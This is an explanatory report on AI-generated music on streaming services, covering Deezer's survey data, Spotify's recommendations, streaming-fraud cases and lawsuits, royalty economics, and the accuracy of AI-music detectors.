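### AI tracks in people's playlists

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), which Deezer published in November 2026, reports that 74 percent of music streaming users didn't think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists, "but 57% of people actually do".

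The two percentages describe different people. The 74 percent comes from the 6,672 streaming users in an Ipsos survey covering eight countries. The 57 percent comes from Deezer's records of just over 53,000 people who joined from other streaming services in October and had playlists that Deezer could check. Nobody compared each person's beliefs with the contents of their playlists. Some of the 57 percent may have known about the AI songs and liked them.

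People who switch to Deezer may also differ from those who stay with their current service. Deezer advertises its stand against AI music, which could attract listeners who had already been finding AI music in their playlists, or those who took care to avoid it.

The 57 percent is also less dramatic than it sounds, because a single track was enough to count. Someone with 2,000 saved songs, one of them AI-generated, counts the same as someone who plays only Breaking Rust. If AI tracks were scattered at random among these listeners, an average of less than one each would produce that figure. The tracks probably cluster, since a person who likes one song by an AI act may save the whole album, and this would make the average higher. Detector errors may also add a little to the 57 percent. Deezer says it wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000, but even that rate could produce a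 false match for almost one in five people with 2,000-song libraries.

Still, this is the best available evidence about AI music outside Deezer. People who switched to Deezer had built their playlists on services that mostly didn't exclude AI music from recommendations, and many presumably came from Spotify, given its size. More than half had at least one AI track in their playlists. Most listeners may therefore have come across AI music, even if it is a tiny part of what people hear. Deezer can't tell how often they played those tracks before switching, so only their previous services could say whether the songs were favourites or had sat unplayed.

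## Whether Spotify's own choices put AI music in front of listeners

Many of the people who brought AI songs with them to Deezer had presumably used Spotify, but nobody has shown how they found those songs. Spotify's software may have recommended them, or friends may have sent them. The charge that Spotify's mess is "of its own making" combines two questions: whether people would have uploaded so much AI music without Spotify, and whether Spotify then put it in front of listeners. Even if Spotify did little to cause the uploads, it may still be to blame for recommending them.

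### Who the uploads are for

Deezer, Apple Music and Tidal all receive a lot of AI music, although their rules differ. AI uploads to Deezer have grown ninefold even though it doesn't recommend tracks it detects as AI-generated. The simplest explanation for all the services is that generators made songs almost free to produce, and distributors will deliver nearly anything to every service.

The most important distributor here is DistroKid, which says it delivers about 40 percent of all new music released worldwide (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*). It also delivered 75.8 percent of a sample of 1,551 AI-made tracks from early 2026. The sample isn't random, because people had submitted the tracks to charts run by a group called the Streaming Integrity Initiative, but DistroKid's share of it is nearly twice its share of new music in general.

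DistroKid's pricing may be part of the reason. Universal sued DistroKid in September 2026, accusing it of distributing unauthorised versions of Universal's recordings and of flooding streaming services with slop. On 4 December DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it charges a flat fee, so it earns nothing extra when a customer uploads more and has no reason to welcome bad actors. But a flat fee also lets customers release more songs at no extra cost, and DistroKid gains a subscriber whenever someone signs up just to release AI songs.

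None of this involves a decision by Spotify. Critics reasonably reply that the AI songs on Deezer and other smaller services may have been made for Spotify. Distributors send each release to many services, and Spotify, the largest, is probably where most uploaders hope to earn money. The growth in Deezer's AI uploads fits this theory well. If uploaders had cared much about Deezer, its decision to stop recommending their songs should have discouraged some of them.

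The same growth could also have come from uploaders who were aiming at YouTube or Apple Music, or who simply wanted their songs to be available everywhere. Some AI music also appears in places where Spotify can't be the explanation. *IncrementDET* (2026), a paper on detecting AI music, describes an audit of tracks that the researchers had planned to use as examples of human music. The tracks came from Jamendo, a site for music under Creative Commons licences. The researchers excluded 53 of them because release dates, formulaic titles and the accounts' other uploads pointed to a group of accounts whose tracks were probably AI-generated. That is a tiny number, and the audit wasn't designed to estimate how much of Jamendo is AI-generated, but it suggests that someone was uploading AI music to a site with a far smaller audience than Spotify's.

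Distributors' records could do much more to settle the question. In October, Universal and Sony asked a federal court in Manhattan to make DistroKid disclose how many tracks its AI detector checks each month, how many it flags, and how much those tracks earn. Houghton (2026), in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*, explains that the labels want the figures for their case against Suno, in which they hope to show that AI-generated songs harm the market for human ones. Nehrkorn (2026), in *Universal und Sony wollen DistroKid zur Herausgabe von KI-Daten zwingen*, also describes the motion as an attempt to obtain data. DistroKid's records would cover a large part of the market, since court filings show that it delivered nearly 12 million tracks to one major streaming service in six months, more than half of all the tracks that service received.

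The argument about Spotify would require a breakdown of the royalties by service. Suppose Spotify supplied 60 percent of the income from AI tracks. That figure would mean little if Spotify also supplied 60 percent of the income from DistroKid's human musicians. If it supplied only 35 percent of the human musicians' income, AI uploaders would seem to depend on Spotify unusually heavily.

The monthly totals could be another test. Spotify stopped recommending AI Personas in September 2026. If people had been uploading mainly to get recommended there, deliveries to every service should have fallen afterwards. The fall would have to come quickly to be informative, because YouTube and Tidal announced their own restrictions before the end of the year.

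Until someone publishes such figures, the case against Spotify on uploads is weak. Spotify's size probably makes AI music more worthwhile to upload, but that incentive isn't a policy choice.

### The Velvet Sundown and Discover Weekly

Critics have better evidence that Spotify put AI music in front of listeners. When the Velvet Sundown released two albums in quick succession in 2025, Spotify's software added the band's songs to people's Discover Weekly playlists. By late September, some of the songs had more than three million plays each, according to Tangermann's *Spotify’s Attempt to Fight AI Slop Falls on Its Face*.

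Besides Spotify's recommendations, the Velvet Sundown got plays from popular playlists made outside Spotify, and then from press coverage. Those playlists could also have led Spotify's software to recommend the band. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told NPR that acts like this one get a burst of listeners when the media cover them and lose most of those listeners once the novelty wears off, Michigan Public reported.

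Nobody has published a breakdown of how many streams came from Spotify's playlists, other people's playlists and listeners' own libraries. Spotify has the data, since its dashboard shows artists these figures for their own music. Spotify left the band's profile up, and the band's creators later changed its biography to admit that AI had composed and voiced all the music.

Other listeners had been complaining about Discover Weekly for longer. Futurism's *Eat Your Slop, Piggies* traces the complaints to an August 2024 post on Spotify's forum. One subscriber there counted four AI songs among the first five in that week's playlist. Listeners judged for themselves which songs were AI-generated, so they may have mislabelled some made by people.

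A user of the forum Hacker News said they had never noticed any AI music on Spotify before a friend sent them some he had made. After they played it, they said, Spotify's recommendations in their usual genres "were all AI".

This is only one anecdote, but it suggests how AI music could spread without anyone at Spotify favouring it. If people who play one AI song tend to play others, the software will link those songs and recommend more of them to anyone who tries one. Bots that play a fraudster's whole catalogue could strengthen the same links, unless Spotify discards their streams before the software uses them. This would also explain why listeners' experiences differ so much. TechRadar's *AI music is flooding Spotify, and subscribers are furious* (January 2026) reported many complaints about Discover Weekly and about Release Radar, a playlist of new releases, but its writer hadn't come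 across any AI songs in either.

Spotify told TechRadar that it "does not promote or penalize tracks created using AI tools". That may well have been true, but it is a weak defence, because software that treats AI music like any other music will recommend it whenever the listening data support it. Spotify chose to allow this, while Deezer had chosen not to a year earlier. Spotify has since changed its mind about AI Personas. It could argue that it needed time to find a fair way of identifying them, but it was still responsible for what it recommended in the meantime.

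### Songs on the wrong artist's page

Some of the most upsetting cases had little to do with recommendation software. A few weeks after the Velvet Sundown became famous, a song called "Together" appeared on the official Spotify page of Blaze Foley, a country singer who died in 1989. The cover showed an AI-generated man who looked nothing like him. Craig McDonald, whose label manages Foley's catalogue, said it had "the authenticity of an algorithm", according to Digital Watch's *Spotify under fire for AI-generated songs on memorial artist pages*.

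The Foley song had come through a distributor called SoundOn. Spotify reported it to SoundOn and removed it for breaking the rules on deceptive content. A company named Syntax Error was linked to both that song and one that had appeared the week before on the page of Guy Clark, another country songwriter, who died in 2016. Spotify removed the second song too, but didn't explain how Syntax Error was able to use either songwriter's name.

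In September 2025, a fake single called "Silkymoon Light" appeared on the Spotify page of Volcano Choir, a side project of Bon Iver's Justin Vernon that had released nothing for more than a decade. It had robotic vocals and a glitchy cover, and it came out one day after Spotify announced new rules against impersonation. Spotify took the song down after Futurism asked about it, and blamed gaps in the "complex supply chain of labels and distributors".

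The failure in all three cases was that a distributor delivered a recording under someone else's name and Spotify accepted the name. AI made the songs cheap to produce, but a human recording could have got onto the same artist pages in the same way. Once there, a song could reach fans who hadn't looked for it, because Spotify's recommendations are partly based on which artist a release belongs to. A new Volcano Choir single, for example, would have been an obvious recommendation for the band's followers.

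Spotify's explanation is accurate but incomplete. SoundOn should have checked who was sending it new Blaze Foley songs, but Spotify decides how much to trust distributors. McDonald said the company could fix the problem "if they had the will to do so", and its later tool for approving releases suggests he was right that it could, at least for artists with someone to manage their page. The tool came too late for some artists. 404 Media heard from several living artists who had found false releases under their names, and Danish publications covered a similar case involving a jazz musician in April 2026.

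### Acts that may have found their own audience

Spotify's choices are harder to connect to the success of Slime Dot, the supposed R&B singer from Las Vegas who fooled GQ. Slime Dot had more than 100,000 monthly listeners on Spotify in 2026. Whoever runs the act had posted an Instagram picture of the singer with Drake. Slime Dot denied being an AI artist in a May interview with GQ, which the magazine first presented as "debunking the AI rumors".

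All that publicity outside Spotify may account for much of the audience, though recommendations may have helped too. A count of monthly listeners doesn't separate people who searched for the name after reading GQ from people who heard one song in a playlist. Spotify didn't respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

Spotify probably had little to do with the surge of interest in Qajar Jazz, an Iranian jazz account that gained listeners after the United States went to war with Iran. Its YouTube videos alluded to resilience and to preserving a culture, and many commenters there seemed to think the musicians were real.

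Spotify can fairly be criticised for not labelling either act as AI. A label might have led some of Slime Dot's listeners to leave, but it wouldn't show that Spotify had brought them to the act. Ingham (2025) reported in *The AI music problem on Spotify (and other streaming platforms) is worse* that the AI country act Aventhis was also popular on Spotify, but a large audience doesn't show how people found the songs.

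### The rumour that Spotify makes AI artists

Some users believe that Spotify itself creates the AI artist profiles on its platform. TechRadar's *Some Spotify users are convinced the platform is creating AI artist profiles* describes a Reddit post about Selah Stone, an AI-generated artist. The poster accused Spotify of "creating fake bios and pictures to hide AI artists". Others on the forum suspected that Spotify was promoting AI music to pay real musicians less.

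Spotify denies that its own choices put AI music in front of listeners. When it announced its September 2025 rules, it said that it does not create or own music, according to BetaNews' *Spotify removes 75 million spam tracks and introduces stronger AI rules*. It repeated this to TechRadar a few months later. In the article about Selah Stone, Rowan Davies adds that every song reaches Spotify through a label or distributor, and that the artist's side creates the profile. Davies also points out that royalties come from a shared pool, so Spotify doesn't profit when an AI act takes streams from a human one.

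The point about the pool is a good one if the AI act is on ordinary terms. The point about distributors is weaker than Davies suggests. If Spotify wanted AI music of its own, it could order it from a supplier, who could send it through a distributor like anyone else. Spotify could have said the same about its ghost artists, whose music came from outside companies. Its denial therefore rules out the crudest version of the rumour but not a deal for cheap AI music.

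Still, there is no good evidence for any version of this claim. Nobody has produced a contract, a payment record or an insider's account. The odd biography on Selah Stone's page isn't good evidence either, because whoever uploaded the music could have used a chatbot to write it.

The ghost artists and the AI-written song summaries help explain why people still believe the rumour despite the denial. Spotify's remix tool will make that denial harder to defend, even though subscribers will be giving the instructions.

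### How often it happens

Individual cases show that Spotify's software recommended AI music to people who didn't want it, and that Spotify put falsely credited songs on real artists' pages. These cases are poor evidence of how common either failure is, because people post about a Discover Weekly playlist full of AI songs but not about an ordinary one.

Spotify had 696 million users in the summer of 2025. If its recommendations had gone badly wrong for only one user in a thousand, almost 700,000 people would have had reason to complain, so even a large number of complaints would not show that the problem was widespread. But complaints could also understate the problem, because listeners who mistake an AI-generated song for a human one have nothing to report. There will be fewer complaints as the music becomes more convincing.

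The largest relevant study of Spotify's playlists, the University of Melbourne's *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?*, uses "AI" to mean Spotify's recommendation software, not AI-generated music. In February 2025, the researchers analysed 2.27 million tracks by 12,333 artists, along with 5,000 playlists from seven English-speaking countries, to see which countries' music the playlists favoured. They found that the software relied heavily on global listening patterns and was less likely than Spotify's editors to include regional music. The playlists it made for every country looked much like the American ones.

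The study shows that outsiders can examine playlists on a large scale, and that recommendation software can favour one kind of music without anyone intending it, but it can't be used to estimate how much AI-generated music Spotify recommends. Someone could run an AI-music detector on a similar sample. Personal playlists like Discover Weekly, which prompt most of the complaints, would be harder to study. Researchers would have to recruit ordinary listeners to share theirs, or set up test accounts and play AI songs on some but not others. The second method would also test the Hacker News user's story directly.

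No independent group appears to have tested Spotify's recommendations since the badges arrived. The record company's report that leaked in December compared how services label AI tracks, not how often they recommend them. According to Houghton, the 50 million slop and spam tracks that Spotify excluded are barred from Discover Weekly, Release Radar and the editorial playlists. But the recommendation software may never have offered most of them to anyone, because it has little data on tracks with no listeners. Spotify would still count those tracks as excluded.

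Checking whether the September change worked requires knowing what was on the playlists before it. For Discover Weekly, an outside researcher would have to find listeners who had saved their old playlists.

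## Who loses money to AI music

When Spotify's software recommends an AI song and somebody plays it for 30 seconds, the uploader's royalty comes out of money that other musicians would have shared. The loss per play is tiny, and the total depends heavily on how many plays come from bots and whether Spotify pays for them.

### One pool, many claimants

If a service has a royalty pool of $1,000,000 and 100 million streams in a month, each stream is worth one cent. If two million of those streams are of AI tracks and the service pays for all of them, the AI uploaders collect $20,000 and everyone else shares $980,000.

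If the service first excludes 85 percent of the AI streams as fraudulent, which is Deezer's figure for 2025, 300,000 AI streams remain out of a total of 98.3 million. The uploaders then collect about $3,050, and the other $16,950 goes to everyone else.

A singer with 100,000 streams that month earns $1,000 if the service filters nothing and about $1,017 if it removes the fraudulent streams. She would earn about $1,020 if there were no AI streams. So bots cost her about $17, and people who listened to AI music cost her about $3.

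The example leaves out what the listeners behind the 300,000 genuine plays would otherwise have done. Some would have played human music, and others might have played nothing. This affects which musicians lose money but not the total they lose, because without AI music they would have shared the full $1,000,000 in either case. If the AI listening is all extra, every musician's income falls by about 0.3 percent. If it all replaces human piano music, the pianists lose the whole $3,050 and the singer loses nothing.

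AI music could also change the size of the pool. Human musicians as a group would break even if AI music attracted enough new subscribers to raise the pool by 0.3 percent, but would lose more than in the example if it drove subscribers away.

Spotify pays royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams a year, which helps human musicians when AI tracks get few plays. If the 300,000 plays were spread over tracks that never reached the minimum, AI uploaders would get nothing and the whole pool would go to other recordings. Tidal gets the same result without a minimum by refusing to pay for fully AI-generated music.

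### Why fraudsters want so many songs

Streaming fraud is older than AI music generators, but it used to require a supply of recordings. A fraudster with one song has to play it a huge number of times to make much money. A million plays of one unknown song from a few thousand accounts will look suspicious, but the same plays spread across a thousand songs look more like the modest success of many hobbyists.

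AI music generators removed the shortage of songs. *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026), an article from the American law firm Venable, describes how uploaders can spread generated tracks over thousands of artist names, moods and search terms, then use bots to play them. Venable attributes the harm to the combination of generated tracks and bots, since unplayed songs earn no royalties and bots need songs to play.

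### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, ran a streaming royalty scheme from 2017 to 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that federal prosecutors charged him in September 2024 with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by using AI to create hundreds of thousands of songs and streaming them billions of times.

Smith started before people could generate a song by typing a sentence into Suno. According to CMU, the FBI described a man who helped him as the chief executive of an AI company. When Smith pleaded guilty, it was still unclear whether his co-conspirators would be charged or which distributors had delivered the songs.

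Prosecutors said Smith needed so many tracks because the services would have noticed abnormal streaming of a single song, according to The Washington Times (2026). He set up thousands of accounts to play his songs continuously. Compton (2026), in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, reports up to 10,000 accounts at a time. Wieduwilt (2026), in *Musician pleads guilty to $8M AI streaming fraud*, reports 1,040 accounts and 661,440 streams a day across Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. The two counts probably describe different stages of the scheme. By Wieduwilt's figures, each account played 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock.

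Smith's bot accounts didn't behave like human listeners, but the play counts of individual songs looked ordinary. The bots generated 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). If those streams were spread evenly over, say, 300,000 songs, each song would have had about 270 plays that month, or nine a day across all four services.

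Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum began in April 2024, too late to affect most of the scheme, but it would have made the scheme somewhat harder. If a quarter of those plays were on Spotify, the average song would have had about 810 there in a year and earned nothing. Smith could have passed the minimum by concentrating the bots on fewer songs, but that would have made each song more conspicuous.

*Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that, according to a prosecutor in court, streaming services had spotted possible fraud and questioned Smith, who lied to them. Wieduwilt is therefore too harsh on the platforms in saying that they did not flag the fraud and that the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects streaming royalties for songwriters in the United States, did so in early 2023. Smith did, however, continue the fraud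 for years.

On 19 March 2026 Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) gives the date as 6 October. Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years. Cooke calls Smith's conviction the first of a streaming fraudster in the United States, though Denmark had already prosecuted one.

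Smith's lawyers argued that he should avoid prison partly because the scam hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters. Prosecutors and industry groups rejected that argument. Smith took $8 million from other people, though each lost too little to notice. Even if the entire $8 million had come out of the $10 billion Spotify paid for music in 2024, a musician who earned $1,000 from Spotify that year would have lost about 80 cents.

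### Universal against DistroKid

Smith needed distributors to deliver his songs and streaming services to count the plays. Companies of both kinds have since faced lawsuits over how well they guard against fraud.

Universal sued DistroKid in federal court in Delaware on 15 September 2026. Sony joined Universal's October request for DistroKid's data but isn't part of the suit.

Universal's evidence about AI includes the output of three DistroKid accounts. One, called Lofi Chill, released 4,562 tracks in twelve months, or more than twelve a day. Chill Flow Radio released 1,901 and Mellow Vibes Radio 1,615, and Universal says a technical analysis found that over 97 percent of the recordings from those two accounts were unedited Suno output. *Universal Music Group verklagt DistroKid* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that Universal also alleges DistroKid kept distributing tracks from an account called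 Lounge Ibiza Cafè after someone had reported their identification codes for streaming fraud to the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group. Other uploads allegedly carried codes copied from legitimate recordings.

None of this is automatically illegal for a distributor. Universal says its suit "is not about" AI music that is clearly labelled. On slop, it accuses DistroKid of deceiving the industry by posing as an ally against mass-produced spam while delivering it in bulk. Universal brings that claim under Delaware's deceptive trade practices law, so it depends largely on what DistroKid promised, and DistroKid advertised itself as "Artist first, always". A distributor that had made no such promise might be harder to sue for carrying Lofi Chill.

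The copyright claims are more conventional and mostly concern sped-up, slowed-down or remixed versions of Universal's own recordings, which someone could make without AI. Universal says DistroKid gave up its claims to some tracks after complaints through YouTube, Meta and TikTok, but left the same tracks on other services. Universal has identified nearly 2,000 suspect recordings and attached 1,000 to the complaint. At the legal maximum of $150,000 each, those 1,000 would cost DistroKid $150 million.

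DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case on 4 December. It called the claim that it lacks adequate filters "flat-out wrong". It said Universal had cited only five instances, out of tens of millions of recordings, in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that streaming services hadn't flagged. It also said Universal's own distribution businesses, including CD Baby and FUGA, would face the same objections.

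DistroKid then argued that Universal, with about 35 percent of the recorded-music market, stands to gain more from inflated streams than a distributor does. That is true only if the bots are playing Universal's music. When they play Lofi Chill, Universal loses more than anyone. In the worked example, it would lose about $5,900 of the $16,950 that goes to fraud, in line with its 35 percent share. Boles adds that DistroKid's argument also amounts to an admission that people are gaming the pool.

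Universal has until 15 January 2027 to answer the motion, and DistroKid's next brief is due on 5 February. Neither side has much precedent to rely on. Universal and two other companies sued the distributor Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore for at least $500 million in 2024, but the parties settled in April 2026 without a ruling on how much checking a distributor has to do.

DistroKid had begun pulling tracks from streaming services by October, as Dylan Smith reported in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit* (2026). *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) reports that some of the affected artists say they did nothing wrong. A week later, Houghton described the support available to them as slow. A mistaken takedown costs an independent musician far more than fraud does. In the worked example, bots take $17 a month from the singer,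 but a mistaken takedown costs her the full $1,000.

### The bot-stream case against Spotify

The rapper RBX, whose real name is Eric Dwayne Collins, sued Spotify in November 2025 on behalf of himself and other rights holders. He claimed that billions of fraudulent streams took place every month "under Spotify's watchful eye" and that Spotify's failure to stop them had cost rights holders royalties, Music Business Worldwide reported.

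The case was about fake streams, not AI music. RBX's main example was Drake, who had 37 billion streams between January 2022 and September 2025. RBX didn't accuse Drake of wrongdoing or name him as a defendant, but if many of those streams were fake, the shared royalty pool would have paid Drake's side money that belonged to others. RAIN News' *Class action vs. Spotify dismissed by judge* mentions a bot farm in Turkey that allegedly produced more than 250,000 of the streams. That is fewer than one in every 140,000 of Drake's total, so RBX would have needed much more evidence to show that bots had noticeably changed anyone's royalties.

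At a hearing in May 2026, Spotify's lawyer argued that the company had no "special relationship" with RBX of the kind a negligence claim would need (Clough, 2026, *Spotify Says Class Suit Over Bots Lacks 'Special Relationship'*). This defence did not depend on how many bots there were. Spotify deals with most musicians through middlemen, which may have helped it argue that it owed RBX no duty.

Judge Josephine Staton dismissed RBX's class action against Spotify on 22 June 2026. She found that RBX hadn't plausibly alleged that the harm to him outweighed Spotify's reasons for its current policies on artificial streams, according to Green, in *California Judge Dismisses RBX's Bot-Farming Class-Action Lawsuit Against Spotify*. DancehallMag's *Federal Judge Dismisses Spotify Bot Lawsuit Involving Drake* noted that he had 21 days to refile. Staton ruled on the complaint alone, before any trial,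 so nobody had to establish how much bot traffic Spotify carries.

Distributors and streaming services each see a different part of a fraud. DistroKid can see that one customer has uploaded 4,562 tracks, while Spotify can see that an account has been playing music for 24 hours without a break. Venable recommends that companies share such signals, but warns that fraud indicators can be wrong and that suspicion of AI shouldn't replace evidence of abuse. Sharing them would probably have exposed Smith sooner. But if one company wrongly flagged a musician, she could lose her income everywhere at once.

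### What Spotify gains or loses

Spotify neither gains nor loses directly when AI tracks on ordinary royalty terms take a bigger share of streams, because it pays about two-thirds of its music revenue into the pool regardless of how the pool is divided. In the worked example, it would have taken in $1,500,000 and kept $500,000 whether the AI uploaders got $20,000 or nothing.

Fraud is slightly different because some fraudsters pay for their bots' subscriptions. Suppose someone buys 1,000 subscriptions at $10 a month to play generated songs. Spotify receives $10,000, puts about $6,700 in the pool and keeps about $3,300. To make a profit, the fraudster has to draw more than $10,000 from the pool, so other rights holders lose at least $3,300, and Spotify gains that month at their expense. If the fraudster uses free accounts instead, advertisers pay for ads played to bots.

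Spotify has little reason to want fraud. Its $3,300 is trivial compared with what it could lose by annoying Universal, whose catalogue it can't do without. It also has to store the tracks, run the filters and pay people to review them. If listeners cancelled because of the songs in their Discover Weekly playlists, Spotify would lose a third of each subscription and musicians would lose the rest.

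Spotify therefore has a financial interest in keeping subscribers and labels happy, and less reason than musicians to care how the pool is divided. That may explain why it acted against AI music mainly after complaints, though the difficulty of identifying AI music is an equally good explanation. Spotify could benefit in the long run if AI music became popular enough to weaken the major labels' bargaining position, but people currently listen to too little of it to threaten the labels much.

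### Lost listeners and lost commissions

Royalties are the easiest loss to calculate, but they may not be the most important one for an unknown band. If Discover Weekly recommends an AI song in place of a band's song, the band loses a stream, worth one cent in the worked example, and may also lose a listener who would have come to a concert. At that rate, a $25 ticket is worth as much as 2,500 streams.

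Filtering out fraud returns most of the money but none of these listeners, because the fraudulent plays come from bots, which don't buy tickets. Only the 300,000 genuine plays compete for people's attention, and they account for just $3,050. Removing AI Personas from recommendations therefore makes more sense as a way to protect attention than to protect royalties.

Composers who work on commission can lose income even if their streams don't fall. A company that might once have paid a composer $300 for music for a training video can now generate something adequate in a minute. These commissions aren't paid from a royalty pool, so the loss doesn't appear in Deezer's or Spotify's figures, and labeling AI music or barring it from royalties doesn't help. The songwriters behind Spotify's ghost artists are especially exposed because few listeners know their names.

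### The $4 billion projection

The Next Web cited a study projecting that AI-music fraud could cost creators up to $4 billion a year by 2028. The figure appears to come from a 2024 study by the consultancy PMP Strategy for CISAC, an international body representing the organisations that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. If so, "fraud" is the wrong word, because that study was mainly about AI music replacing human music. It estimated that about 24 percent of music creators' income would be at risk by 2028. It assumed that AI music would take around 20 percent of streaming services' music revenue by then, and around 60 percent of the revenue of music libraries, which supply ready-made tracks for films, advertisements and videos.

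The assumption that AI music will reach 20 percent of streaming looks much too high so far. Excluding fraudulent streams, AI music probably made up less than half a percent of Deezer's streams in July 2026, so its share would have to grow more than fortyfold. Half a percent of the $10 billion Spotify paid out in 2024 is $50 million, and even several services of Spotify's size would not bring the total near $4 billion.

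The comparison has limits, since people probably hear more AI music on services other than Deezer. AI music's share of Deezer's streams also at least doubled between late 2025 and July 2026, and two more years of growth at that rate would make 20 percent less far-fetched. But if most of the growth comes from bots, a service that detects them won't pay for those streams.

The figure for music libraries may be closer to the truth, because a video producer choosing background music has little reason to care who made it. Streaming data can't settle this; that would take sales records from the libraries or a survey asking composers how many commissions they have lost.

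## Whether AI music can be detected well enough to label it

The software that Deezer and Tidal rely on looks for traces that music generators leave in the audio. It catches nearly every unaltered song from the generators it covers. But it can miss most of these songs if someone changes their pitch, and it has trouble with songs that are only partly AI-generated.

### Traces in the spectrum

Most music generators first produce a compressed description of the music, then use a decoder to expand it into sound. The expansion leaves faint traces that do not depend on the melody or style.

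*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), a paper from Deezer's researchers, explains where the traces come from. A typical decoder stretches a signal by inserting zeros between its values and then smoothing the result with a short filter. Inserting zeros copies the signal's frequency spectrum (its energy at each frequency) to higher frequencies. Music has most of its energy at low frequencies, so each copy adds a small peak at a higher frequency, where a natural recording has little energy. The filter is too short to remove all the peaks.

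If one layer of a decoder turns 6,000 values a second into 48,000, peaks appear at every multiple of 6,000 hertz from zero to 24,000 hertz, the highest frequency such a recording can hold. That makes five peaks. Decoders use several layers, and each layer copies the peaks from the layer before. Encodec, a widely used decoder, stretches its signal by 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 times in all, which leaves 161 peaks. At 48,000 values a second, they would be 150 hertz apart.

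The researchers trained one decoder four times, using three music collections and different random starting points, and found the peaks in the same places every time. A company would therefore have to change the decoder's design to get rid of them, because training on better music wouldn't work.

One detector averages the spectrum over the whole song, which blurs the melody, and compares the remaining peaks with patterns it has learned. It caught every test song from Suno v3.5 and from the version of Udio it had trained on, and it identified 99.97 percent of the human-made tracks as human-made. But it caught only 39.83 percent of songs from a Udio version it hadn't trained on, perhaps because Udio had changed its design. Anyone running such a detector needs sample songs from each new generator, and some uploads will get through before those samples are available.

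### Learning from examples

Other detectors learn to recognize AI music from large collections of songs. The best-known collection, SONICS, has more than 97,000 songs, some from Suno and Udio and some by people. The SONICS paper also introduces SpecTTTra, a classifier that looks for patterns across an image of a song's spectrum. SpecTTTra caught 96 percent of songs from the Udio version on which Deezer's method failed, but only 78 percent from an old version of Suno, on which Deezer's method was almost perfect.

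If most of a classifier's human examples are classical and most of its AI examples are rap, it may learn to recognise rap rather than AI-generated music. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) avoided this by running 25,000 human recordings through several decoders, so that the human and AI examples contained the same music. Their classifier reached 99.8 percent accuracy.

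Researchers found that the detector worked by looking for traces of particular decoders and labeling everything else human. A "human" result therefore means only that the software found none of the traces it was built to detect. The researchers also warn against reading a detector's score as the percentage of a song that is AI-generated. King (2026) writes in *Human Enough?* that a score of "93% human" is a good one, but that platforms can treat such estimates as verdicts, which harms independent artists.

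### Changing the pitch or the speed

Anyone with free audio software can disturb the traces that detectors rely on. When Afchar and colleagues shifted the pitch of songs by up to two semitones, added noise or saved them in a low-quality format, their classifier's accuracy fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero. Further training on altered songs restored it. The researchers compare maintaining a detector to updating antivirus software, since somebody will always find an alteration that it wasn't trained on.

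Speed changes are an especially difficult problem because people speed up songs for TikTok without trying to evade detection. Playing a song 10 percent faster raises every frequency by 10 percent, so a peak at 6,000 hertz moves to 6,600. A detector that looks for peaks at fixed frequencies will then miss it.

Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, measured how well detectors work on altered songs. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of AI tracks that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. Deezer's older method scored 0.998 on unaltered songs from Suno v5 and 0.008 after random speed changes.

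Their solution, developed with Deezer, uses the fact that changing a song's speed multiplies all its frequencies by the same number. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the pattern of peaks sideways without changing its shape. The detector slides a reference pattern along the scale until it finds the best match, which also shows how much someone changed the speed. It scored 0.986 on altered songs after training on similar ones. It still often fails when someone shifts a song's pitch without changing its length, scoring 0.279 on Suno v5, though the researchers think a different cut-off for flagging songs could improve that.

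Compression usually harms detection less than changes in pitch and speed do. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on 361,166 tracks. Its retrained version of Deezer's older method missed 12.3 percent of AI tracks after ordinary MP3 compression, but 93.6 percent after a change of pitch and speed. One of the neural classifiers missed only 4.2 percent after the same change, but it wrongly flagged far more unfamiliar human music as AI than Deezer's method did.

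### Music on television

Detectors have even more trouble with television, where music often lasts a few seconds and plays under speech. *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring* (López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated test called AI-OpenBMAT. The researchers took 476 human-made tracks of the kind that television producers use, had Suno v3.5 continue each one, and mixed both versions with speech at realistic volumes to make 3,294 one-minute excerpts.

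One classifier that had reached 99.97 percent accuracy on clean music had an F1 score of 0.276 on the simulated broadcasts, and the best of the four detectors scored only 0.611. Even barely audible speech reduced every detector's performance by about 10 percent.

*Assessing AI-Generated Music Detection in Real-World Broadcast Monitoring* (López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, August 2026) followed this with a test on 40 hours of real television audio, a dataset called BAMM. About half the hours contain AI music. The clips come from an archive that monitors more than 4,200 channels, and their low quality makes the test harder. The score of a classifier trained on clean music fell from 0.992 to 0.186. Training it on mixtures of music and speech raised the lower score to 0.472.

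These scores may even be too high. To make sure the AI clips were AI-generated, the researchers kept only music that five detectors had all flagged in its clean form, and one of the five was the clean-trained classifier they later tested. The dataset therefore excludes AI music that is hard to recognise even in a clean recording.

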